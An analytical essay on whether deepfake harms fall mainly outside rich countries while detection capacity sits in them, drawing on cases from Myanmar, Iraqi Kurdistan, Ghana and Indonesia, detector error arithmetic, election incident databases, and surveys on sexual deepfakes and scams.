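# Where deepfake harms fall and where the capacity to detect them is located

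## What is the claimed mismatch, and what does detecting a deepfake require?

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that generative AI has made or altered to show a real person or event falsely but realistically. Deepfakes are used in fraud, sexual abuse and politics, and fact-checkers, forensic specialists and software developers try to tell them from authentic recordings. Many journalists and researchers hold that the means of detecting deepfakes are mostly in rich countries and were not designed for the places where much of the harm occurs.

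A case from Myanmar illustrates the claimed mismatch. In March 2021, soon after the military coup, a video appeared in which a detained politician, Phyo Min Thein, described giving gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi, the deposed leader. His face and voice seemed distorted, and journalists and social media users suspected a deepfake. As the human rights organisation WITNESS recounted later that year, amateurs ran the clip through an online detector, which rated it fake with more than 90% certainty. They did not know how such tools work or when they fail, and had no forensic expert to ask. The video was probably real. Meanwhile, the military government had added corruption charges against Aung San Suu Kyi that built on the politician's statements.

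### Terms

Synthetic media means any image, audio or video that generative AI has made or altered, whether or not it is meant to deceive. Deepfakes are synthetic media that misrepresent real people or events. Some specialists define deepfakes more narrowly. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, which describes a test collection for detectors, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) use the word only for video that impersonates a speaker and call wholly generated scenes "AI video", though they add that the two categories have started to merge. The wider definition is more useful for elections and wars, where an invented missile strike can matter as much as an invented speech.

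A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing, mislabelling or reusing real footage. WITNESS (2020), which calls them "shallowfakes", cites a survey of coronavirus fact-checks in which 59% of the videos were existing material, reworked or put in a false context. One showed an Indonesian market but was presented as the market in Wuhan. A detector is no help with such a clip because it would correctly find no trace of AI.

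Detection capacity covers everything needed to reach a reliable verdict in time: detectors, training data, experts, fact-checkers, computing power and platform staff. The definition is deliberately broad. The Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* reports that workshop organisers concluded tools would not be useful without investment in much else, after meeting in May 2020 with about 40 people from journalism, human rights, technology and forensics. "Global South" is a loose term for Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, and some writers prefer "Global Majority".

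### From posting to verdict

Less than two weeks before the election of 20 October 2024 in Iraqi Kurdistan, a news outlet with ties to the Kurdistan Democratic Party posted a two-minute audio clip on its Facebook page, which has about four million followers. In the clip, two men discuss rigging the vote. The caption identified them as Bafel and Qubad Talabani, brothers and members of the rival Patriotic Union of Kurdistan. The fullest record of what followed is *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, Facebook's owner.

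A platform can easily recognise a fake when it is posted only if the tool that made the file has marked it. This provenance marking is signed metadata or an invisible watermark, added when the media is made, that records its origin. Meta's systems read such metadata and label files automatically, but at the time of the ruling they did so only for still images. For audio and video, the company relied on uploaders to disclose their use of AI, which someone who means to deceive is unlikely to do.

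The file then degrades as it spreads, because social media and messaging apps re-encode uploads, often at lower quality, and each move between apps can alter it again. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), WITNESS's framework for judging detection tools, draws on cases its experts examined to explain that detectors work best on high-resolution, near-original material. Poor quality is why the tools failed on a blurry video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. Forwarded clips can also be hard to find. RNW Media's *When the Fakes Borrow the Trust* reports that much political material in Zambia travels through WhatsApp groups, where it comes from a cousin or a workmate and outside fact-checkers cannot observe it. Someone in the group has to send them the clip, preferably an early copy.

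In Kurdistan the clip was public, and two users reported it. Meta closed the first report automatically. An internal system had also flagged the post as likely to go viral, but the company judged that it was not spreading fast enough to merit human review. The second report was also unsuccessful, and Meta upheld its decision on appeal based on an automated classifier's score. The post drew about 200,000 views. A report can be effective only if a moderator who understands Sorani Kurdish sees it before the vote. Meta did have people with the language skills working on the election, and they found three other posts with the same audio, which had more than 1.5 million views in total.

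A journalist checking a clip usually begins with an automated score. This requires access to a detector that covers the clip's language and format, and someone who can interpret the result. Fact-checkers quoted in *The Growing Threat of Audio Deepfakes and Why It's Difficult to Fact-Check*, from the West African fact-checking organisation Dubawa, complain of detectors' conflicting answers, false alarms and fees. Chatbots are a poor substitute. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated media, even media they had made themselves.

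Hard cases need an expert who has enough time and can work in the relevant language. WITNESS runs a service that passes suspicious files from journalists to volunteer specialists. One file, a purported conversation between the commander and the chief of staff of Sudan's army, went unexamined because, anlen writes, no available team could process Arabic. A specialist told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that even with samples of the speaker's voice and skill in spectral analysis, checking audio takes time and the result may still be wrong. In the Kurdish case, Meta sent the audio to a news outlet outside the region and consulted a member of its "Trusted Partners" network of civil society groups and researchers. They pointed to stilted dialogue, disjointed background sound and the ratings of several detectors.

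Expertise can also make detection software unnecessary. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own campaign speech as a deepfake. Specialists quickly judged it authentic without a detector (Agunwa and Cobbinah, 2025). There were several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter, which together would have been very hard to fake. The candidate was seeking what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing authentic evidence as AI-made.

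A finding affects the public only once someone publishes it in a language the audience reads and under a name the audience trusts. In Uganda, a fact-check carried by allAfrica in December 2025 challenged a video of President Museveni on simple grounds. His voice was too clear for an outdoor crowd, and a reverse image search led to a related TikTok video. In Kurdistan, by contrast, Meta had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers during the election, and political parties fund most of the region's media, so a verdict from one outlet might have looked partisan.

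The remaining requirement is action by the platform. In the Kurdish case, Meta obtained an assessment that the audio was probably fake, but it labelled some copies and left others, including the one users had reported, unlabelled. Meta said that labelling every copy might catch posts that debunked the clip, an explanation the Oversight Board found unconvincing. The label was also unavailable in Sorani Kurdish, although Facebook itself is available in that language. The missing translation and the decision to label only some copies did as much to keep readers uninformed as any weakness in the detectors. By contrast, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that Britain's election regulator is still developing a system to notify candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting.

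### How a detector works

Developers train a detector on many files they know to be authentic or AI-made. The detector scores each file, and the training program adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce the difference between the score and the correct answer. After many rounds, the scores separate the two groups because generators leave faint traces, which differ from one generator to the next. Some detectors can identify files from generators absent from their training data, but Roca and colleagues found that high and consistent performance also depends on training with a diverse range of generators. Their collection therefore contains a few samples from each of many sources, including 43 image generators and 40 methods of producing speech.

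The same logic applies to a file's other properties. A detector trained on clean studio speech is working outside the conditions it was tuned for when it analyzes a walkie-talkie intercept from Sudan, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Partial fakes cause a related problem, because a mix of authentic and cloned voices can push the verdict on the whole file either way. Another type of detector compares a clip with verified recordings of one person. It suits presidents, but anlen and Wojciak mention a local journalist in Venezuela for whom too little public material existed. Small changes to a file can also overturn a result. In one test they cite, a detector correctly identified an AI-generated image, then passed it as authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution.

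A detector normally outputs a number, such as 0.92, and the user or the developer picks a threshold above which the file counts as fake. A false positive is real media flagged as AI-made, and a false negative is AI-made media passed as real. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more fakes through. A score of 0.92 can be read as a 92% chance that the file is fake only if someone has checked, on similar files, that about 92 in 100 with that score were fake. That check may not have been done for compressed clips in Burmese or Khmer.

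Even a detector with known error rates does not settle the matter, because the answer also depends on how common fakes are among the files that people submit to it. Let *p* be the share of fakes among those files, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches, and *f* the share of authentic files that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged files that really are fake is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

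If a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of authentic clips, its results on 1,000 clips depend on how many are fake. If half are fake, it flags 450 fakes and 50 authentic clips, so 90% of its flags are correct. If only 20 are fake, it flags 18 fakes and 98 authentic clips, so about 16% of its flags are correct. A passed clip is more likely to be authentic when fakes are rarer. One in ten passed clips is fake in the first case, and about one in 440 in the second.

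A tool that serves a journalist with a handful of dubious clips may therefore be useless to a platform scanning millions of ordinary ones. Where politicians exploit the liar's dividend by routinely calling real footage fake, more of what reaches fact-checkers will be authentic, and false positives will do more of the harm. Myanmar seems to be an example. It is also harder to show that a file has not been manipulated than to find a manipulation. This is one reason the specialists whose verdicts Roca and colleagues reproduce use three labels: likely manipulated, likely authentic, and "inconsistent" for files on which they could reach no conclusion.

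### Where the idea of a mismatch came from

WITNESS began its work on deepfakes with an expert meeting on 11 June 2018, summarised in its *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018). Its regional consultations started a year later. In São Paulo, on 25 July 2019, journalists, fact-checkers and activists asked for detection tools that were cheap, accessible and explainable. WITNESS's workshop report, *Deepfakes*, described deepfake detection as "a luxury" until they had an easy way to trace even an old video recirculating on WhatsApp. At the University of Pretoria, on 26 November 2019, participants had seen the methods available to computer scientists and feared a long wait before these reached local media or grassroots groups (WITNESS, 2020). In March 2020, 35 people from South and Southeast Asia met in Malaysia and asked for shared forensic capacity and a database of experts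 whom journalists could call, according to WITNESS's *Workshop report from 1st regional meeting*.

Focus groups in 2021 raised the problem that wide access to detection tools also helps forgers, who can learn from a detector how to evade it. Participants mostly leaned towards controlled access through trusted intermediaries, but they also wanted open tools because they doubted that the intermediaries would reach the most exposed communities.

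These meetings are good evidence of what practitioners lacked but weak evidence of how much harm this caused, since WITNESS chose the participants and most of the discussion concerned future threats. According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, its specialists reached no reliable result in 36% of the cases they analysed in later work. Those cases are also a selected sample, since journalists presumably send in the clips they could not resolve themselves.

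The vocabulary came later, beginning in 2021, when WITNESS wrote of "detection equity", meaning fair access to detection tools and to the skills for using them. The phrase "detection equity gap" was in use by 19 November 2024, when it appeared in a post by anlen. *TRIED* defines it as the gap between what detectors can do technically and their practical use where they are most needed. The following summer, anlen (2025) argued more strongly in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* that tools built for English-language laboratory conditions constantly break down in the multilingual, under-resourced places that need them most.

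### Three claims in one

WITNESS's definition of the mismatch covers how well tools work in practice, but not where most deepfakes cause harm. The popular version goes further by combining three claims that could each be true or false independently.

One claim is that the harms of deepfakes fall heavily outside rich countries. Incident records can test this if they don't simply reflect where there are the most journalists to report incidents. Rich countries have cases too. In Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fabricated video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing and calling off the vote.

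Another claim is that detection capacity is concentrated elsewhere. Researchers can check this more easily than the other two claims, by locating tools, datasets, forensic experts, fact-checkers and moderators, and measuring how detectors perform on different faces and languages.

The hardest part of the claim to establish is that the difference makes the harm worse. This requires some reason to think that a quicker or better verdict would have changed what people believed or did. Connolly won her election. In Kurdistan, the party whose allied outlet had posted the audio came first and the party accused in the audio came second, but the Oversight Board's ruling does not show whether the clip changed any votes, or whether a prompt label in Sorani would have reversed the effect.

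## Where do recorded deepfake incidents occur, and can the counts be trusted?

No one keeps a complete register of deepfakes, so researchers studying where they occur rely on lists of cases that became public, usually through the news. The people who compile these lists disagree about what to include.

### The main election counts

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body in Switzerland, examined all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents, and 80% of the countries had at least one. In announcing the study, IPIE (2025) described the database as covering "all reported political uses of GenAI", which includes voter targeting as well as deceptive clips, so the total is not a count of deepfakes alone. Candidates and parties produced a quarter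 of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while 46% had no known source. IPIE classed 69% of the incidents as having a harmful role in the election, which leaves about 67 that did not, so articles that report 215 cases of deepfake disinformation are wrong. The civil society alliance CIVICUS reports in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* that 38% of the incidents linked to national parties and candidates were beneficial, with 16% devoted to civic outreach or accessibility.

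Surfshark's count covers only deepfakes, but over more years. Surfshark sells VPNs and other security software, so it stands to gain from worry about online threats. Its researchers search news reports for incidents, and by October 2026 they had found 235 in 46 countries, going back to 2020 (Gibson, 2026, *Surge in election-related deepfakes*). The United States had 87, Europe 38, India 19, South Korea 16, Taiwan 13 and Indonesia seven.

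Gibson writes for a South African technology site but gives no figure for Africa. The four Asian countries just named had 55 incidents, 80% of the Asian total, so Asia had about 69. Oceania had four. Subtracting the incidents recorded elsewhere from the total leaves about 37 for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and Canada together, so Africa had at most about 37. Together, these places had 16% of the incidents but have more than a quarter of the world's people.

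An earlier edition, Surfshark's *Global map* (2025), does include Africa, where 20% of the countries studied had experienced an election deepfake, compared with 21% in Asia, 31% in Europe and 40% in South America. North America ranked lowest by share of countries affected, at 13%, but highest by share of people living in affected countries, at 78%, because those countries include the populous United States and Mexico.

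The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a US think tank, ran its own tracker. GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports 133 deepfakes in 30 countries, and a significant deepfake campaign in 39% of the elections held since autumn 2023. Surfshark's proportion in 2025 was almost the same, at 33 of 87 countries. IPIE's figure of 80% is about twice as high, probably because it counts more kinds of use. A study by a Catalan observatory of AI ethics, described in Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries*, arrived at a figure in between.

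Measures like these, which record only whether a country had any case, depend less on how thoroughly incidents are reported than totals do, because one noticed incident is enough for a country to be counted. They are good evidence that deepfakes have reached elections on every inhabited continent, but they do not show how many incidents there were.

### What counts as one incident

A single entry may represent one clip or hundreds. GMF counts several deepfakes with the same narrative as one instance if they appeared at around the same time. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to sort clusters of news articles. One of its entries, *AI-Generated Deepfakes Undermine Election Integrity Worldwide* (OECD, 2024), covers the United States, Britain, India and South Africa. AIM can also record one event several times. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for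 AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), it groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that newspapers take up again a month later may be entered as a new event. This probably inflates the totals for countries whose scandals get long coverage.

India shows that the number of recorded incidents can differ greatly from the volume of AI-generated material. Surfshark's 2025 edition cites an estimate that Indian parties spent $50 million on AI-generated content in the 2024 general election. Surfshark's later count for India lists 19 incidents over about six years. Both figures could be accurate, because much of that content was not deceptive and the count covers newsworthy episodes rather than every file.

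### How a case gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a database. The harm must occur and be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, someone must make a record that survives, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. Biases at each filter multiply. Dramatic cases with articulate, English-speaking victims are the most likely to get through.

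Incident counts depend partly on the language in which compilers search. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which drew mainly on English-language social media posts and news. The compilers started with material from the United States and hoped to add other countries with the help of local partners. They included cheapfakes but initially left out audio-only recordings. AI-generated audio features in 69% of the instances GMF tracked, and although some of those are videos, the restriction could exclude many incidents. It would have excluded the vote-rigging clip from Iraqi Kurdistan.

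GMF's staff followed Google news alerts and concentrated on English-language media, with selected examples in other languages. According to the methodology in GMF's *Spitting Images*, when only a small or local outlet had reported a deepfake, they looked for the original and for a second source, such as another outlet or a fact-checking organisation. This is a sensible way to exclude rumours, but it also excludes true cases from places where only one newsroom covers deepfakes. GMF also took leads from the AI Incident Database (AIID), so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

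AIID depends on submissions. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors who had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 reports, most of them after happening to read an article. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, caution that such data reflect reporting behaviour more than what occurred. Most of the reports come from American or European newspapers, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), which also found that three countries account for 60% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another public repository. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures based on such databases, lists as a limitation that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and other AI actors.

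Africa's share of recorded AI incidents is far below its share of the world's population. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, calculates that African incidents made up about 1.3% of those in AIM and 4.2% of those in AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so if incidents followed population, its share would be about 15 times higher in AIM and between four and five times higher in AIID. Only about a tenth of the world's internet users live in Africa, but even if incidents followed the number of internet users, its share would be nearly eight times higher in AIM and more than twice as high in AIID. These figures cover all AI incidents, although deepfakes, scams and similar harms make up most of the African ones.

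Africa's share is three times higher in AIID, whose editors search African news sources and fact-checking services, than in AIM, which takes what a news intelligence platform delivers. The comparison is imperfect because AIM splits some stories and uses different definitions, but the gap is what one would expect if search effort drives the totals. Journalists at the news site Rest of World started a tracker of AI in elections because, one of them told GIJN, Western outlets were looking less at elections in Latin America, Africa or Asia.

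A search in Brazil suggests how much a local effort can add to international counts. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, a US-based group that investigates disinformation, logged 78 confirmed or alleged political deepfakes during Brazil's 2024 elections. That is about twice the roughly 37 incidents in Surfshark's count since 2020 for Africa and all of the Americas outside the United States combined. The 78 figure comes second-hand from AI CERTs, a training company, and includes allegations and municipal races that an international tracker might pass over. An equally intensive search in the United States would also find more incidents than Surfshark did.

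News searches seem to miss many of the deepfakes shared in private groups, and reliance on such groups varies by country. WhatsApp carried 25 of the 78 Brazilian clips, but in Surfshark's 2026 data, messaging apps, phone calls and websites together account for about 5% of the incidents with a known channel.

### A worked comparison of the United States and India

The table below divides some of Surfshark's totals by approximate populations.

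| Country or territory | Incidents | Population (millions) | Incidents per 10 million people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kosovo | 4 | 1.6 | 25 |
| Slovakia | 5 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Taiwan | 13 | 23 | 6 |
| South Korea | 16 | 52 | 3 |
| United States | 87 | 347 | 2.5 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 69 | 1.4 |
| Indonesia | 7 | 285 | 0.25 |
| India | 19 | 1,460 | 0.13 |

Per head, the United States has about 19 times as many recorded incidents as India. To see what this implies, let *r* be the true number of incidents per head in a country and *c* the chance that any one of them enters the count. Recorded incidents per head are then *r* × *c*, and

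(*r*US / *r*India) × (*c*US / *c*India) ≈ 19.

If the true rates in the United States and India are equal, differences in recording must explain the entire 19-fold gap. For example, if an American incident had an 80% chance of being counted, an Indian incident would have about a 4% chance.

The funnel makes that less extreme than it sounds, because the filters can have an enormous combined effect without any one of them being severe. As an invented example, suppose 90% of American incidents and 55% of Indian incidents get past each of the six filters. At the end, 53% of the American incidents and just under 3% of the Indian ones are left, a ratio of 19.

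Differences in recording may not explain the whole gap. India has a large English-language press, so English-language searches should miss less there than in Mozambique or Myanmar. The true rates may also differ. The United States holds primaries and a very large number of state and local races, and a larger share of its people are online. Its count for the first nine months of 2026 was 34, already above the 28 for all of 2024, when it elected a president. The American total per head is also 1.7 times Britain's, and because the English-language press covers both countries well, a difference of that size could be real. If Americans faced three times as many incidents per head as Indians, an American incident would need to be about six times as likely to be recorded as an Indian one, which is easier to believe than 19 times. But nobody has measured either ratio, and Surfshark's data contain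 only their product.

Population may also be the wrong thing to divide by. A national campaign has a handful of leading figures to impersonate whether two million people vote or a billion do, so dividing by population pushes small countries up the table and India down. Taiwan, South Korea, Slovakia and Kosovo all rank above the United States, and English is not the main language in any of them. The United States has 87 recorded incidents to India's 19, a ratio of less than five to one, but the ratio per person is 19 to one. Because the gap depends so much on the denominator, and neither ratio corrects for missed cases, these figures cannot be used to rank the two countries by the harm they suffer.

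### Places with little detection record few incidents

These counts include a fabricated clip only if someone has recognised it as fake, or at least suspected it. A country with a low count may therefore have few deepfakes, or it may have many and nobody able to identify them.

This circularity weakens the evidence both for and against a mismatch between where harm falls and where detection capacity is located. The United States has many forensic specialists and also leads the incident tables, but it would lead them even if deepfakes were spread evenly across the world, because capacity helps to produce the records. Gaps in the records are weak evidence for a mismatch, because treating them as missed deepfakes assumes that the mismatch exists, when there may have been no deepfakes to record.

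The counts may also include authentic media. GMF deletes an entry if someone proves that the media was authentic, but proving this takes expertise. A video like the Myanmar confession, which an online detector rated as fake but was probably real, could stay on a list because nobody was able to prove it authentic.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking at trends, because a constant bias cancels out when a country is compared with itself a year earlier. This does not help with comparisons between countries, and the bias may not stay constant. CIVICUS notes that comprehensive data on electoral deepfakes in 2025 are unavailable because news coverage declined. Some uses of AI would go unrecorded even with more coverage. In its *AI Democracy Initiative*, the German Council on Foreign Relations found that campaigns often have little incentive to disclose their use of AI.

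### Sexual deepfakes

News counts are an even poorer guide to sexual deepfakes, since few victims want publicity. Surveys of victims depend less on forensic detection, because a girl who never posed nude does not need an expert to tell her that a nude photograph of her is fake. However, surveys still miss victims who do not know that the images exist.

The best international data come from a project by UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. Interviewers visited households and questioned about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, and the researchers scaled up the national rates with population and internet-use data. Newswav's *UNICEF warns of rapid rise in AI-generated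 child sexual abuse material* lists the countries as Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and the Dominican Republic in Latin America and the Caribbean; Serbia, Montenegro and North Macedonia in the Balkans; Tunisia and Morocco in North Africa; and Pakistan and Armenia.

UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) gives results for nine of these countries, excluding Morocco and Tunisia. In North Macedonia, 4.3% of children said that someone had used AI to make sexual images or videos of them in the previous year. The share was 4.1% in the Dominican Republic, 3% in Brazil, 2.2% in Colombia, 1.4% in Mexico, 1.2% in Pakistan, 0.6% in both Armenia and Serbia, and 0.4% in Montenegro. This amounts to about 1.1 million children across the nine countries, half a million of them in Brazil.

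These percentages are imprecise because they rest on few cases. Montenegro's 0.4% is about four children in a sample of 1,000, and Pakistan's estimate of 280,000 victims rests on about a dozen children. Even with perfect random sampling, North Macedonia's figure would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be confident that its rate is higher than Brazil's, though it is clearly higher than Montenegro's. UNICEF Innocenti warns against ranking countries on its abuse figures because children's willingness to tell an interviewer varies with stigma and with what they recognise as abuse. A country's figure may be high partly because children there feel able to speak. Some victims will also be unaware that the images exist, which would make all the figures too low.

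The survey shows how few cases a news-based record can capture. Across the wider project, which covered 21 countries and used seven indicators of technology-facilitated sexual abuse, children told no one in more than 40% of cases, and fewer than 1% of cases reached the police, a social worker or a helpline. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws on three public repositories that rely mainly on English-language reporting, and it includes 1,331 child-related AI incidents of every kind. One incident can have many victims, but the gap between that count and 1.1 million children in nine countries in one year is still vast.

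Official channels give no better comparison. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images that they believed were faked, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. This number exists because Britain has a service where children can report such images. In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation runs a helpline and has warned of a rise in cases involving minors, some as young as six, according to The News' *DRF report warns of spike in minors’ cases, AI risks* (2026). These records reflect who knows about a service and trusts it.

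None of the 11 countries in the UNICEF study is both large and rich, so a comparison with such countries has to draw on other surveys. FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns* reports that the child-safety organisation Thorn found one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 20 had been a victim of deepfake nudes. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* adds that only 34% of victims had told a parent. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* reports that a George Mason University survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18 put the share of victims at more than a third, about six times Thorn's figure. Neither survey suggests that American teenagers are safer than Brazilian or Dominican ones.

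*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey that put the same questions to more than 16,000 adults in ten rich and middle-income countries. The questions covered sexual images taken, made or shared without consent, and threats to share them. Rates were lowest in the European countries and South Korea and highest in Mexico, Australia and the United States, so they did not follow national income. The survey is indirect evidence about deepfakes because altered images were the least common form of abuse, and the fieldwork is more than three years old.

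### AI-assisted fraud

The most striking regional gap in fraud appears in *Global State of Scams* (2025), a survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets for the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit organisation. In both Africa and South America, 41% of respondents said they had lost money to scams in the past year, compared with 24% in North America and 20% in Europe. Scammers approached people at more similar rates, 68% in Africa and 66% in North America, so the regions differed more in how often the scams succeeded. Average losses per victim were larger where fewer people lost money, at $2,885 in Austria compared with $130 in South Africa, although developing countries lost a larger share of their GDP.

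The survey covers all types of scam, of which shopping scams are the most common, and does not separate out those that used AI. Doing so by asking victims would be hard, because they often cannot tell whether the voice on the phone was cloned.

There is also reason to doubt the levels. GASA recruited respondents from online panels, and its African results come from only four countries, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. GASA's *Measuring What Matters* explains the validation and stricter quality checks added in 2026. GASA's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), which used the new method, found that 9% of American adults had lost money or data. The 2025 results imply roughly 21% for the United States and Canada, once Mexico is removed from the North American average. Gallup, which drew its sample at random, found that 6% of American adults were victims of a scam in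 2025. Africa's rate would still be about twice Europe's if the older method exaggerated losses by the same proportion everywhere, but nobody has shown that it did.

Vendors' figures add to the uncertainty. In the survey for LSEG's *Global Fraud Report 2026* (2026), around a third or more of respondents in the United Arab Emirates, Canada, Australia and the United States said they had been targeted by a financial scam in the past two years, while people in places like the Emirates, Switzerland and Spain seemed more susceptible to losing money. Sumsub, which sells identity verification, reported that deepfake incidents grew by 88% in Nigeria, 74% in Ghana and 291% in Côte d'Ivoire (The Herald Ghana, *Deepfake incidents rise 88% in Nigeria, 74% in Ghana*, 2026). Growth rates without starting numbers don't show where harm is concentrated, because a 291% increase could be a rise from 11 cases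 to 43 or from 1,100 to 4,300.

### More victims or higher risk?

The claim that deepfake harms fall heavily outside rich countries can mean that most victims live there, or that a person there faces a higher risk. Most victims of sexual deepfakes and fraud probably do live there, mainly because most people do. Rich countries have less than a quarter of the world's internet users. If all internet users faced equal risk, more than three-quarters of victims would live elsewhere, and if users in rich countries faced twice the risk, about 60% still would. The surveys from Brazil, the Dominican Republic and Pakistan suggest that the risk outside rich countries is not negligible.

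Evidence of a higher individual risk is much weaker. It consists of the regional gap in scam losses reported by GASA, and AI's contribution to those losses is unknown. Surveys of sexual deepfakes do not show a gradient by income, but their methods differ too much to rule one out. International counts of election deepfakes can neither establish nor rule out a higher risk. Better evidence has to come from records made within individual countries by people who knew the language and actively looked for fakes.

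## What happened in Indonesia and India, and who identified the fakes?

Indonesia and India both have fact-checkers who work in local languages and publish their reasoning, so readers can follow individual cases from posting to verdict. Parties and candidates produced much of the best-known synthetic media in the two countries and released it under their own names, so nobody needed a detector to identify it. The makers of the deceptive fakes mostly remain unknown, and the verdict on these fakes often rested on a statement from the person depicted or on the original footage.

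### Open use of AI in Indonesia's 2024 election

On 6 January 2024, less than six weeks before Indonesia's presidential and parliamentary elections, Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted a fake video in which Suharto asked Indonesians to vote for its candidates. Suharto, the general who founded the party and ruled the country for 32 years, had died in 2008. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* cites an Indonesian report that the party made the video itself, and reports at least 4.5 million views. Chen, of CNN, found that it had spread from X to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube.

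The video is a deepfake because software cloned a real man's face and voice, but it probably didn't deceive many people. Suharto's death was common knowledge, and Aksa posted the clip on his own accounts, explaining that it was meant to remind people how important their votes were. The objections were ethical and legal. Some X users thought it immoral to revive a dead man for a campaign speech, and a researcher at an Indonesian election group told BenarNews that campaigns should put a disclaimer on anything they make with AI. Golkar's share of the parliamentary vote rose by about three percentage points from 2019, but no evidence connects the rise to the video.

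Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidency, used AI differently, in a campaign that turned him into a chubby cartoon. He was a former general whose record from the Suharto years troubled many voters. AI-drawn pictures of him and his running mate, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, appeared on billboards and in television advertisements. *Safeguarding Democracy* (Heinmaa and Schaible, 2025), a study for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, describes how the drawings earned him the nickname *gemoy*, or "adorable", and helped to distance him from his military past. More than half of the electorate was born after 1981, so many voters remembered little or nothing of that past.

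The cartoon was synthetic media but not a deepfake, because nobody could mistake it for a photograph. Some critics thought it gave a false impression of the man, which no detector can measure. Heinmaa and Schaible also describe "buzzers", who push a storyline online either for political clients or as volunteers. Indonesians have used the word in politics since 2009, and some advertising companies now run smear campaigns as a business. Anyone who makes a deceptive clip in Indonesia therefore has an existing network to distribute it.

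### Fabricated recordings of Indonesian politicians

One of the earlier deceptive clips of the campaign showed the outgoing president, Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, apparently speaking Mandarin. The footage came from a speech he gave in English at a gala dinner in the United States in 2015. According to a press report republished by APSN (2024), a network that follows Indonesian politics, the 80-second video came down immediately, but copies spread on messaging services, especially among people who wanted to portray Jokowi as pro-China. The original footage survived, so anyone who saw both versions could tell that the clip was fake.

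In late January 2024, a video circulated with the supposed voice of Surya Paloh, chairman of the NasDem party, scolding Anies Baswedan, the presidential candidate NasDem supported, over his poll numbers and debate performances. The audio was presented as a private telephone call, so there was no public original to compare it with. Another fake, a flattering one, showed Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic, which would appeal to devout Muslims.

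Unusually, a survey examined how voters received these last two clips. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) draws on face-to-face interviews with 2,020 voters across 34 provinces. Interviewers visited in November 2023 and again between 2 and 9 February 2024, and reached 1,919 people in both rounds. In the second round, they showed every respondent both videos, then asked whether the respondent had come across them before and whether the events had really happened.

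| | Had seen or heard it before | Believed it happened | Doubted it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paloh scolding Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% |
| Prabowo speaking Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% |

Muhtadi and Wihardja call this low exposure and low impact, but "low exposure" is debatable. Indonesia had about 204 million registered voters, so if people remembered correctly, some 47 million had encountered the Paloh audio within about two weeks. Still, more people, about 48%, had heard an ordinary political story, that nepotism influenced the court ruling that allowed Jokowi's son Gibran to stand.

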